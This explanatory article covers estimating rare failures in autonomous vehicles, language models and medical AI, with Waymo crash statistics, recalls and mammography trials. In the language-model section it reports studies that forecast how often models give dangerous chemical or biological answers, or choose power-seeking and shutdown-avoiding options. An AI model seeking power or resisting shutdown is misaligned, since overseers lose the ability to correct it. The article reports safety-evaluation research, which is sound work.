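In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to decide when a car in the surrounding traffic should make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in. They used reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow.

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggled because uneventful data far outnumbered the few informative moments, a problem called the curse of rarity. Dense reinforcement learning deletes the uneventful moments and joins up the rest, so the network learns only from the critical ones. In one comparison, this removed 99.3 percent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, while an otherwise identical one trained on all the data did not.

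The weights also have to stay manageable. The weight of a whole drive is the product of the weights of its altered manoeuvres, so hundreds of small changes can multiply into an extremely large or small number. Feng and colleagues let most cars behave normally most of the time and changed only selected manoeuvres.

In tests on 400 metres of simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed 1.58 times per 10 million tests in normal traffic and 3.2 times per thousand in the trained traffic. After weighting, the rate from the trained traffic matched the rate from normal traffic within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the rate to within 30 percent took about 91,000 tests in the trained traffic instead of 190 million in normal traffic, a 2,100-fold reduction. This was smaller than the roughly 20,000-fold increase in crash frequency because the crashes had unequal weights.

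The researchers then put a real car on two test tracks and surrounded it with computer-generated traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. Testing in normal traffic would have required more than 20 million tests on each track.

These speed-ups measure how quickly the method estimates the crash rate in simulated normal traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads. The tests varied the movements of other vehicles and the shape of the road but left out weather, roadworks and traffic rules, so a police officer waving cars through a red light would never appear. Feng and colleagues say that engineers could add such conditions if they collected enough data.

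### What a certificate covers

Arief and colleagues tried to avoid unknowingly underestimating the failure rate by calculating an upper bound on it. Their method assumes that making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. For example, if a car crashes when the vehicle in front brakes gently, it should also crash when that vehicle is closer and brakes harder.

A single safe test therefore clears a whole region of milder situations. The method treats every situation that no test has cleared as dangerous, though many may be safe. The uncleared region must contain every failure, so its total probability is at least the true failure rate. A neural network simplifies the region's boundary without excluding any uncleared situation. The final tests concentrate on the most probable points in each part of the region, so that the estimate does not miss any part.

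The certificate limits the chance that the estimate will fall more than a chosen percentage below the true rate, but the estimate can still be far too high. In a car-following test, Arief and colleagues calculated that 1,000 simulations would give a precise bound in about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for ordinary sampling.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that may not hold on a real road. It assumes that a more extreme situation is never safer, but a pedestrian who runs faster may get out of the way in time. Engineers must also know the probability distribution of the simulated situations, and that distribution must have thin tails, so the proof would not cover the power laws that Chen and colleagues fitted to sudden changes in acceleration. The guarantee also doesn't cover any hazard that the simulator leaves out.

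### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

Developers can now generate some hazards missing from their driving data with world models, which are neural networks trained on recordings to predict how a scene will develop. Wayve's GAIA-2 and Nvidia's Cosmos, both released in 2025, can produce realistic driving video. An engineer could use such a model to generate video of a sofa on a wet motorway without waiting for a fleet to encounter one.

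A generated scene can expose a failure, but it does not show how often that failure would occur. Estimating that frequency with importance sampling requires the scene's probability in real traffic, which a convincing video does not provide. O'Kelly and colleagues make the same point about any search that only looks for crashes, because engineers need to know which crashes are likely enough to address first.

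A world model can also be wrong about what happens next. It may have learned from separate recordings what sofas and motorways look like, but have few or no examples of how drivers swerve around a sofa. The car could then pass the test in simulation and fail on the road, or the reverse. Searching real recordings for rare scenes, as Mobileye's Meteor does, avoids invented behaviour but can only find events that a camera has already recorded.

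### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem. Their test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while a widely used model answers billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test what would happen with many more queries.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might produce 999 refusals and one harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimated the probability p that each query would produce the unwanted behaviour. That probability is more informative than a single answer, much as a near miss is more informative than the absence of a crash.

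The researchers converted each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and plotted the scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that scored higher. Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores should often fall close to a straight line on this graph, so they fitted a line to the top ten scores and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p for the worst query by a constant factor, which is 0.75 in this invented example.

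| Number of queries | Likely p of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 queries would forecast that the worst of 100,000 would produce the behaviour about one time in 50.

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and it was too low 34 percent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72 percent of the time.

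The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent must have been off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000.

The method did better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a chosen danger level, with an average error of about 0.8 powers of ten, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. In a separate test, the researchers forecast how often instructions about a model's role would lead it to choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 1.05 powers of ten, compared with 4.1 for the bell curve. This test used multiple-choice questions, so real behaviour might differ.

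Most of the risk can come from many queries that are each unlikely to cause harm, rather than from the single worst query. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 percent. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for forecasts based on the bell curve.

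All these forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the test queries, but people trying to misuse a model may change their approach when it fails, and ordinary users may find new uses for it. The experiments covered increases of up to a thousandfold in the number of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but going from a thousand test queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase, a thousand times larger than any they checked.

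### Probabilities too low to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied outputs so rare that ordinary random testing would probably never produce them. They used small language models and specified exactly how often each possible input occurs, so each output had a definite probability to estimate.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce a rare output, with activation extrapolation, which estimates the output's probability from the model's internal numbers. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling.

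*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) examines outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. One method it describes can get more information from the same inputs by splitting each set of the model's internal numbers into a part that favours the rare output and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder turns 10,000 real samples into 100 million artificial ones.

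The artificial samples are realistic only if the two parts vary independently. The method removes simple correlations between them, but more complicated links can remain and bias the estimate. The calculation for redundant software has the same weakness.

Both papers estimate the chance that a model will choose one particular word or word fragment, given a well-defined set of inputs. In real use, harmful advice can take many forms and nobody knows exactly what millions of people will type, so even a precise estimate of this kind is not yet a real-world failure rate.

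### Whether simulated crash rates match real ones

A simulator can contain only the surprises that its makers or its data supply. Faster sampling adds no new ones, so the best test of a simulator is whether its crash rates match those on real roads. Chen and colleagues say that few simulators using driver models fitted to real traffic get even the order of magnitude of the crash rate right. One earlier simulator produced a reasonable rate only after its developers adjusted the predicted collisions by several orders of magnitude.

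Their comparison shows how much a simulation's result can depend on one assumption. With the bell curve, the simulated human drivers never crashed, and the rule of three puts their crash rate at least 23 times below the real one. Importance sampling would have reached the same wrong answer sooner. Only the heavy-tailed curve brought the simulated rate close to the real one.

Chen and colleagues say the mix of crash types also agrees with studies of real driving. In the heavy-tailed simulation of human drivers, about 80 percent of crashes were rear-end collisions and 20 percent involved a vehicle cutting in. This check is useful because a simulator that produces too many crashes of one type and too few of another can still get the total right by chance. But all these crashes were between vehicles on a highway, so the match is not evidence that a simulator can predict collisions with pedestrians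 or debris.

Liu and Feng warn that errors in simulated driving can make a car look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Engineers need data from real driving to find out which. By Kalra and Paddock's method, it takes about 96 million miles to measure the rate of a once-per-million-mile crash to within 20 percent, compared with billions of miles for deaths. Engineers can therefore check a simulator's predictions for common crashes long before its predictions for fatal ones.

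## What driverless fleets have shown on public roads

One driverless fleet, Waymo's, has now driven enough miles for its more common kinds of crash to be measured with some precision. By the end of June 2026, its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the vehicle) in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo (2026) announced the crash figures for this distance in a post on September 24, and they were still the newest in late November.

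### Waymo's crash record

Waymo compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes, and the nines are per mile.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human baseline | Reduction | Waymo's nines | Human nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
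| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 8.0 | 6.7 |

Waymo is about three quarters of a nine better than human drivers on the two milder outcomes and 1.3 nines better on the worst. The 1.3 figure is the least certain because it is based on three crashes. The 95 percent interval for a count of three runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so even if the human baseline is exactly right, the true reduction could be from about 85 to 99 percent.

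Waymo's baseline of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles is nearly four times Kelly's rough figure for human drivers. Much of the gap probably comes from how Waymo calculates the baseline.

### How the human baseline works

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo uses state police crash records and official estimates of how far people drive in each area, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. Across the United States in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing Waymo's vehicle count with the human crash count would therefore make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

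NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to account for them. If the recorded crashes are 68 percent of the total, this correction multiplies the rate by about 1.5. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag crashes or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its cars' advantage slightly.

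Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the parts of a city where its cars drive most. Busy central streets have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs, so this is fairer than a plain city average. The resulting injury baselines range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

The comparison does not cover freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow. Waymo also can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Quartz (2026) cites analysts who say the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The results therefore describe Waymo's cars only in places the company chose, which don't cover the full range of human driving.

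The total also combines many software versions. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* gives Waymo's distance through June 2025 as 96 million miles, so nearly two thirds of the current total came in the following year. Waymo correctly says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group for a useful comparison, but the combined average could hide a recent version that is worse than the others.

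### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund, corrected for underreporting by removing the driverless crashes that a person would not have reported, rather than adding the crashes that people fail to report (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Until 2025 the rule covered even trivial contact, and one report described a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Teoh and his colleagues reduced 1,692 reports from 2021 to 2024 to 977 separate incidents, then dropped about a quarter, such as crashes on private property or with a person driving. For each of the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company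 name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo's driverless fleet, which had driven about 50 million miles.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
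| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The overall reduction is half a nine, or roughly two-thirds, with a 95 percent interval from 60 to 75 percent. What a reasonable person would report is subjective, but the researchers erred against Waymo by counting every "maybe" as a crash that would be reported. Counting only the 25 of 64 crashes that were a definite yes would make the reduction about 88 percent.

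The Austin result is very weak evidence because it is based on only two crashes. Waymo's true crash rate there could be anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

The two studies disagree about how often human drivers in San Francisco are in injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 crashed vehicles per million miles in such crashes, while Waymo's baseline is 6.71, more than five times as high. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the rest probably comes from location, since IIHS used the whole urban area and Waymo weights its baseline towards the streets its cars use. The choice of baseline shifts the comparison by about seven tenths of a nine, as much as Waymo's whole advantage in injury crashes. Even against the lower baseline, IIHS found that Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco was about 76 percent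 lower than human drivers'.

About half of the crashed Waymos in the IIHS study were empty, so fewer people were at risk. This helps explain the lower injury rate, but not the fall in airbag deployments, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

The same comparison is not possible for Waymo's competitors. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not. The researchers found 50 crashes worth reporting for Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in 2023, and 10 for Zoox, but had no mileage from which to calculate crash rates. A comparison for Tesla would require both a crash count and a total distance, with miles driven with a safety driver separated from miles driven without one. Figures from Chinese operators would also need a human baseline from the same streets, with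 the same definition of a crash.

### A steady lead over human drivers

Waymo's safety advantage over human drivers appeared early and has grown little since. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026; ADS means automated driving system) cites an analysis of Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, which found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human baseline. Understanding AI reported the same 80 percent reduction at 96 million miles, and it is now 82 percent at 271.3 million. The improvement from 80 to 82 percent is only about a twentieth of a nine, over a 38-fold increase in total distance.

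Because these are running totals, early crashes can mask later improvement. Airbag crashes allow a rough check. Waymo had 34 in its first 96 million miles and about 46 in the next 175 million, so the rate fell by about a quarter, from 0.35 to 0.26 per million miles. That would be a gain of 0.13 of a nine in a year, but with counts this small, the drop could easily be due to chance. Waymo also entered new areas and may have revised its method between the two releases.

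The gain is slow partly because even a perfect driver can't prevent every crash. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40 percent less often. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear collisions make up 88 of its 183 injury crashes. Waymo's injury rate could therefore level off because of other people's mistakes, even if the company removed nearly all of its own.

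Total crashes are therefore a poor measure of the march of nines once a car drives well. A better measure would count only crashes that the car caused or could reasonably have avoided. Someone would have to judge this for every crash, and Waymo leaves fault out of its comparison partly because fault is a legal question.

### Why 271 million miles do not settle the question of deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it does not publish a separate rate for them. The IIHS data allow a rough estimate of the human rate. Human drivers in the four areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is twice the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, mainly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and covers only ordinary city streets.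 At 2.2 per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about six involvements in 271.3 million miles.

Teoh and colleagues found no reported fatal crash of a driverless car through the end of 2024. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks robotaxi incidents, dates the first to January 2025. Waymo's serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contains only three crashes, so the number of fatal crashes through June 2026 is at least one and probably no more than three. The number could be higher because Waymo leaves a crash out of that category if it cannot obtain a police report.

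| Fatal crashes so far | 95% interval for the expected number | Same interval as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 0.4% to 93% |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 4% to 121% |
| 3 | 0.62 to 8.8 | 10% to 147% |

If Waymo has been in only one fatal crash, the data are just barely enough to conclude, at the usual level of confidence, that its fatal crash rate is lower than human drivers'. With two or three, its true rate could still be higher. The conclusion therefore depends on a single crash, which may not even have been Waymo's fault.

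The estimate of six is also rough. It comes from earlier years, leaves out Atlanta, and doesn't weight the cities by how much Waymo drove in each. Fatal crash rates vary widely by place and time. In *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found a 7.5-fold difference between Memphis and Boston, and a rate 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as during the day on weekdays. If the right number for human drivers were five instead of six, even one fatal crash would be too many to show that Waymo was safer.

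Waymo's distance is within 2 percent of the 275 million miles in the RAND report, but that figure applies to a fleet with no deaths and uses the national death rate. With the higher local rate, the same method gives a requirement of about 136 million miles with no fatal crash, 215 million with one, 286 million with two, and 352 million with three. Waymo's distance is between the requirements for one and two fatal crashes.

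The milder crashes provide some indirect evidence about deaths. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues warn in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* that performance in minor crashes may not predict performance in severe ones, because the mix of crash types is different. Fatal crashes more often involve a single vehicle, a pedestrian or cyclist, or two vehicles meeting head-on. Waymo does especially well on some of these. It had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 expected for human drivers, and 7 injury crashes with pedestrians, compared with 93 expected. But it had 9 head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, compared with 13 expected, and that difference could be due to chance.

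Waymo has also rebuilt fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulator and put its own software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now. The test can't reveal fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, because it only includes crashes that happened with human drivers.

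Waymo's cars are probably involved in fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, but the data on fatal crashes do not yet prove it. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers "We Don't Know". That is too pessimistic about injuries but reasonable about deaths.

A crash in Phoenix on November 16, 2026 shows how quickly Waymo's serious-injury count could change. According to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*, a speeding car hit a stationary Waymo and pushed it into another. One person, reportedly the driver of the speeding car, had life-threatening injuries. If the police record the injury as serious, the crash could add two to a total that stood at three in June, because Waymo counts vehicles regardless of fault.

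### School buses and closed lanes

A car can break an important safety rule many times without hitting anyone, so its crash rate does not change. American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo cars drove past such buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company issued a recall in December 2025, which for a robotaxi usually means a software update. It said every car had already received the corrected software by November 17.

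The update did not end the problem. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining on November 6, 2026 whether the repair had worked, and most of the reported incidents had happened after the date Waymo said the software was in place. Waymo's cars in Austin kept passing school buses even after the school district helped the company collect training data on them. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions.

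Engineers repeatedly saw the fault in how the vehicles responded to stopped school buses, and had help collecting examples, but still did not remove it. Models of reliability growth are often built on the assumption that engineers remove a fault once they have seen it. The situation was also predictable, since every American driver's handbook covers stopped school buses. Some of the difficulty of the last nines evidently comes from faults that developers know about but can't reliably fix.

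Miles are a poor unit for this failure because a car can't make the mistake on a street without buses. The natural measure is failures per stopped bus, just as it is failures per demand for a reactor's shutdown system. Twenty violations would mean three nines if the cars had encountered 20,000 stopped buses, but only one nine if they had encountered 200. Nobody outside the company can tell which is closer without a count of the stopped buses.

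Closed freeway lanes have been another recurring problem. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes a June 2026 recall, issued after cars drove past signs marking closed ramps. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that the company filed two more recalls in November, within days of losing access to California's freeways. One was for a similar fault involving closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned junctions where a person directs traffic.

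The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives California's reasons for the ban. Three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and a fourth had tried to pass a highway patrol car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The state called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury connected with the closed lanes. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes and notes that Waymo had no final repair, so it was keeping its cars off freeways for the time being.

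None of this contradicts the crash record, which excludes freeways from its comparison. But a car that ignores a line of cones puts the construction workers behind them in great danger, and 11 such entries without an injury are weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they are consistent with an injury rate as high as about one in four entries.

### When thousands of cars share one driver

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the November recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One of the two faults was that cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. If one human driver misunderstands an officer's signal, the next may well understand it, but thousands of cars with the same software can all fail for the same reason, which is known as common-cause failure. One successful update can also correct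 them all.

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, led to another kind of common-cause failure. Traffic lights went out across much of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped at dark junctions, adding to the traffic jams. Waymo later said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm that this was safe. So many requests came in at about the same time that some cars had to wait for an answer.

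An example with invented numbers shows why a system that works well on ordinary days can break down like this. Suppose 1,000 cars each send a request for help once every five hours, and each request takes two minutes to answer. The company receives 200 requests an hour, which keeps about seven people busy. If a power cut makes every car send a request once every ten minutes, the company receives 6,000 an hour and needs 200 people to answer them. A staff of 20, nearly three times the number needed on a normal day, would be only a tenth of the number needed during the power cut.

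If cars ran into trouble independently, the worst hour of the year would bring only moderately more problems than an average hour, and average failure rates would be enough for planning. Those rates don't prepare a city for problems that affect a whole fleet at once. A fleet with an excellent record per mile could still block a city's streets on the day of an earthquake, when ambulances most need them clear.

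The Verge Today notes that incidents in which cars block junctions or delay emergency vehicles rarely appear in the reports Waymo must send to the government, because those reports are about crashes. In early March 2026, a Waymo in Austin blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting. A delay like that could lead to a death but would not be counted as a crash.

### Help from people at a distance

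In remote assistance, a person elsewhere advises a driverless vehicle when it requests help. Waymo's remote staff give its cars extra information about unusual scenes. They might confirm, for example, that a lane is closed. In remote driving, a person controls the steering and brakes directly. Teoh and colleagues complain that the federal crash reports do not distinguish between the two.

Remote assistance can prevent a failure only if the car detects that it needs help and stays safe while it waits. A connection and a person must also be available in time, and that person must understand the scene well enough to give the right advice.

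The car's ability to detect trouble limits how much the other three steps can achieve. If it misses one in ten of the situations it can't handle, even perfect advice prevents at most nine in ten of the resulting failures, a gain of one nine. If each of the four steps works 99 percent of the time, independently, help arrives and succeeds about 96 percent of the time, a gain of 1.4 nines. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar scenes, and this therefore matters more than the quality of the staff. The power cut was a failure of the third step, because the cars requested help but could not all get it quickly.

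Whether a car can wait safely depends on where it is. On a quiet street it can usually stop for a minute, though this annoys the people behind it. On a freeway, a stationary car is a serious hazard, and at 65 miles per hour a car covers nearly 1,000 feet in the ten seconds someone might need to look at the scene and reply.

Critics sometimes argue that a car that needs remote assistance is not really driving itself. Waymo replies that this assistance has been part of the design from the start and has helped it expand safely, and that an independent audit found that its program follows industry best practices. It adds that its cars could not have such low crash rates unless they could handle most of the difficult situations that people handle.

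The reply is convincing about crashes. The published rates measure the whole service, including its remote staff, and a passenger has little reason to care which part prevented a collision. But those rates can't show how many nines the software would have on its own, or how often each car requests help. Unless cars request help less often as the fleet grows, a fleet ten times as large will need about ten times as many remote staff, and even more during a power outage.

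## What clinical trials and deployed medical AI have shown

Human drivers complete more than 99.999 percent of miles (five nines) without an injury crash, but doctors doing difficult work are often less than 99 percent reliable (two nines), and sometimes less than 90 percent (one nine). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 69.9 to 71.7 percent for Germany's mammography programme, where two radiologists read each image. That is about half a nine per cancer. A machine can therefore match clinicians at a level of reliability that would be far too low for driving.

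Counting failures is harder in medicine, because the right answer may not be known for years. A woman with a clear mammogram may find a lump 18 months later. Cancers that cause symptoms after a clear screening and before the next one is due are called interval cancers. According to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, they make up around 30 percent of cancers in screened women. Even after an interval cancer is found, it may be unclear whether anyone made a mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists looked again at the mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers. They saw possible signs of cancer in 37 and nothing abnormal in the other 82.

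The harm also depends on which cases a system misses. A system that detects 90 of 100 tumours has one nine of reliability whether the ten it misses are slow-growing or fast-growing, but missing fast-growing tumours is much more dangerous.

### How 99 percent accuracy can produce mostly false alarms

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the disease.

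Suppose 100,000 people take a test with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity, for a disease that affects one in 1,000 of them. The test finds 99 of the 100 people who are ill. It also wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 who are healthy, or 1 percent. Only 99 of the 1,098 positive results, or 9 percent, are correct.

The share of alarms that are real is sP/(sP + (1 − c)(1 − P)), where s is sensitivity, c is specificity and P is prevalence. In the table, sensitivity stays at 99 percent while the number of nines in specificity increases.

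| Specificity | False alarms | Real cases found | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 999 | 99 | 9% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

In a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, 92 percent of the original test's alarms would be correct. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of a test for a rare disease. If 100 people in 100,000 were ill, a program that told everyone they were healthy would be 99.9 percent accurate while missing all 100 cases.

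### The Swedish mammography trial

The strongest evidence on AI in screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial whose full results appeared in The Lancet in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, AI rated the risk of cancer, then one radiologist read the low- and medium-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support.

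The figures below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, HealthDay (2026), Diagnostic Imaging (2026) and an expert panel's paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
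| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The gain in sensitivity is large for screening but adds only about an eighth of a nine of reliability per cancer. Among women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumours are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1 percent with AI and 60 percent without.

False alarms outnumbered cancers, as expected from the screening arithmetic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives figures for the first 80,033 women. With AI, radiologists called back about 22 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in about six, so nearly three quarters of those called back did not have cancer.

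The sensitivity figures probably overstate the benefit. A cancer counts as caught if screening found it and as missed if it appeared before the next screening, which makes it an interval cancer. The published rates imply about 338 cancers caught and 82 missed with AI, against 262 and 93 without. AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers, if it prevented any. Later screenings would have found some of the other additional cancers, and some might never have caused symptoms. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

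### Why 106,000 women were too few

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13 between counts this size. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The results were still enough to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had chosen beforehand.

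A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting a true 12 percent reduction in interval cancers would need about 590,000 women in each group, or 11 times as many as MASAI had. Deaths from breast cancer are rarer than interval cancers and take longer to occur, so a trial that measured them would have to be larger still or run for much longer.

A new kind of mistake would be even harder to detect. If AI support caused one additional fatal miss for every 20,000 women, the trial would have included two or three such misses among its 82 interval cancers. If a failure never occurred among the 53,043 women screened with AI, its true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000, by the rule of three.

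Every mammogram in the trial was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial measured how well radiologists work with AI, not how well the AI would do alone. A radiologist can catch a tumour that the software rates as low-risk. If the software worked alone, that tumour would be missed unless another safeguard caught it.

### Eye screening without a specialist

In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a screening decision without a clinician interpreting the image. The software examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Its trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary-care clinics. For disease that was more than mild, the system had a sensitivity of about 87 percent and a specificity of about 90 percent, exceeding the trial's thresholds of 85 and 82.5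 percent.

That is slightly less than one nine of sensitivity. Only about 200 of the participants had the disease, so the margin of error was about five percentage points either way. The low threshold made sense because the disease usually develops slowly and patients repeat the test, typically after a year. Many people with diabetes also skip their eye examinations, so their alternative was often no test. Patients go to an eye specialist if they test positive or if the software cannot read their photographs.

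### Chest X-rays that no radiologist reads

Oxipit's ChestLink has had European clearance since 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist, but only those it rates as "high-confidence normal". A radiologist reads the rest. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a Danish study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink identified 120 of the 429 normal X-rays as normal. It could therefore have reported 7.8 percent of all the X-rays without a radiologist.

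Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* gives ChestLink's sensitivity for the 1,100 abnormal X-rays as 99.1 percent, or two nines, so it wrongly cleared about ten of them. Those ten were about one in 13 of the roughly 130 X-rays it would have reported alone, so the reliability of those reports was only a little over one nine.

Many abnormalities on a chest X-ray are harmless, so larger studies have counted clinically significant misses. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a British study in which ChestLink cleared 10,247 X-rays. Clinicians had called 426 of these abnormal, and 15 had clinically significant abnormalities, or roughly one in 700 of the X-rays cleared.

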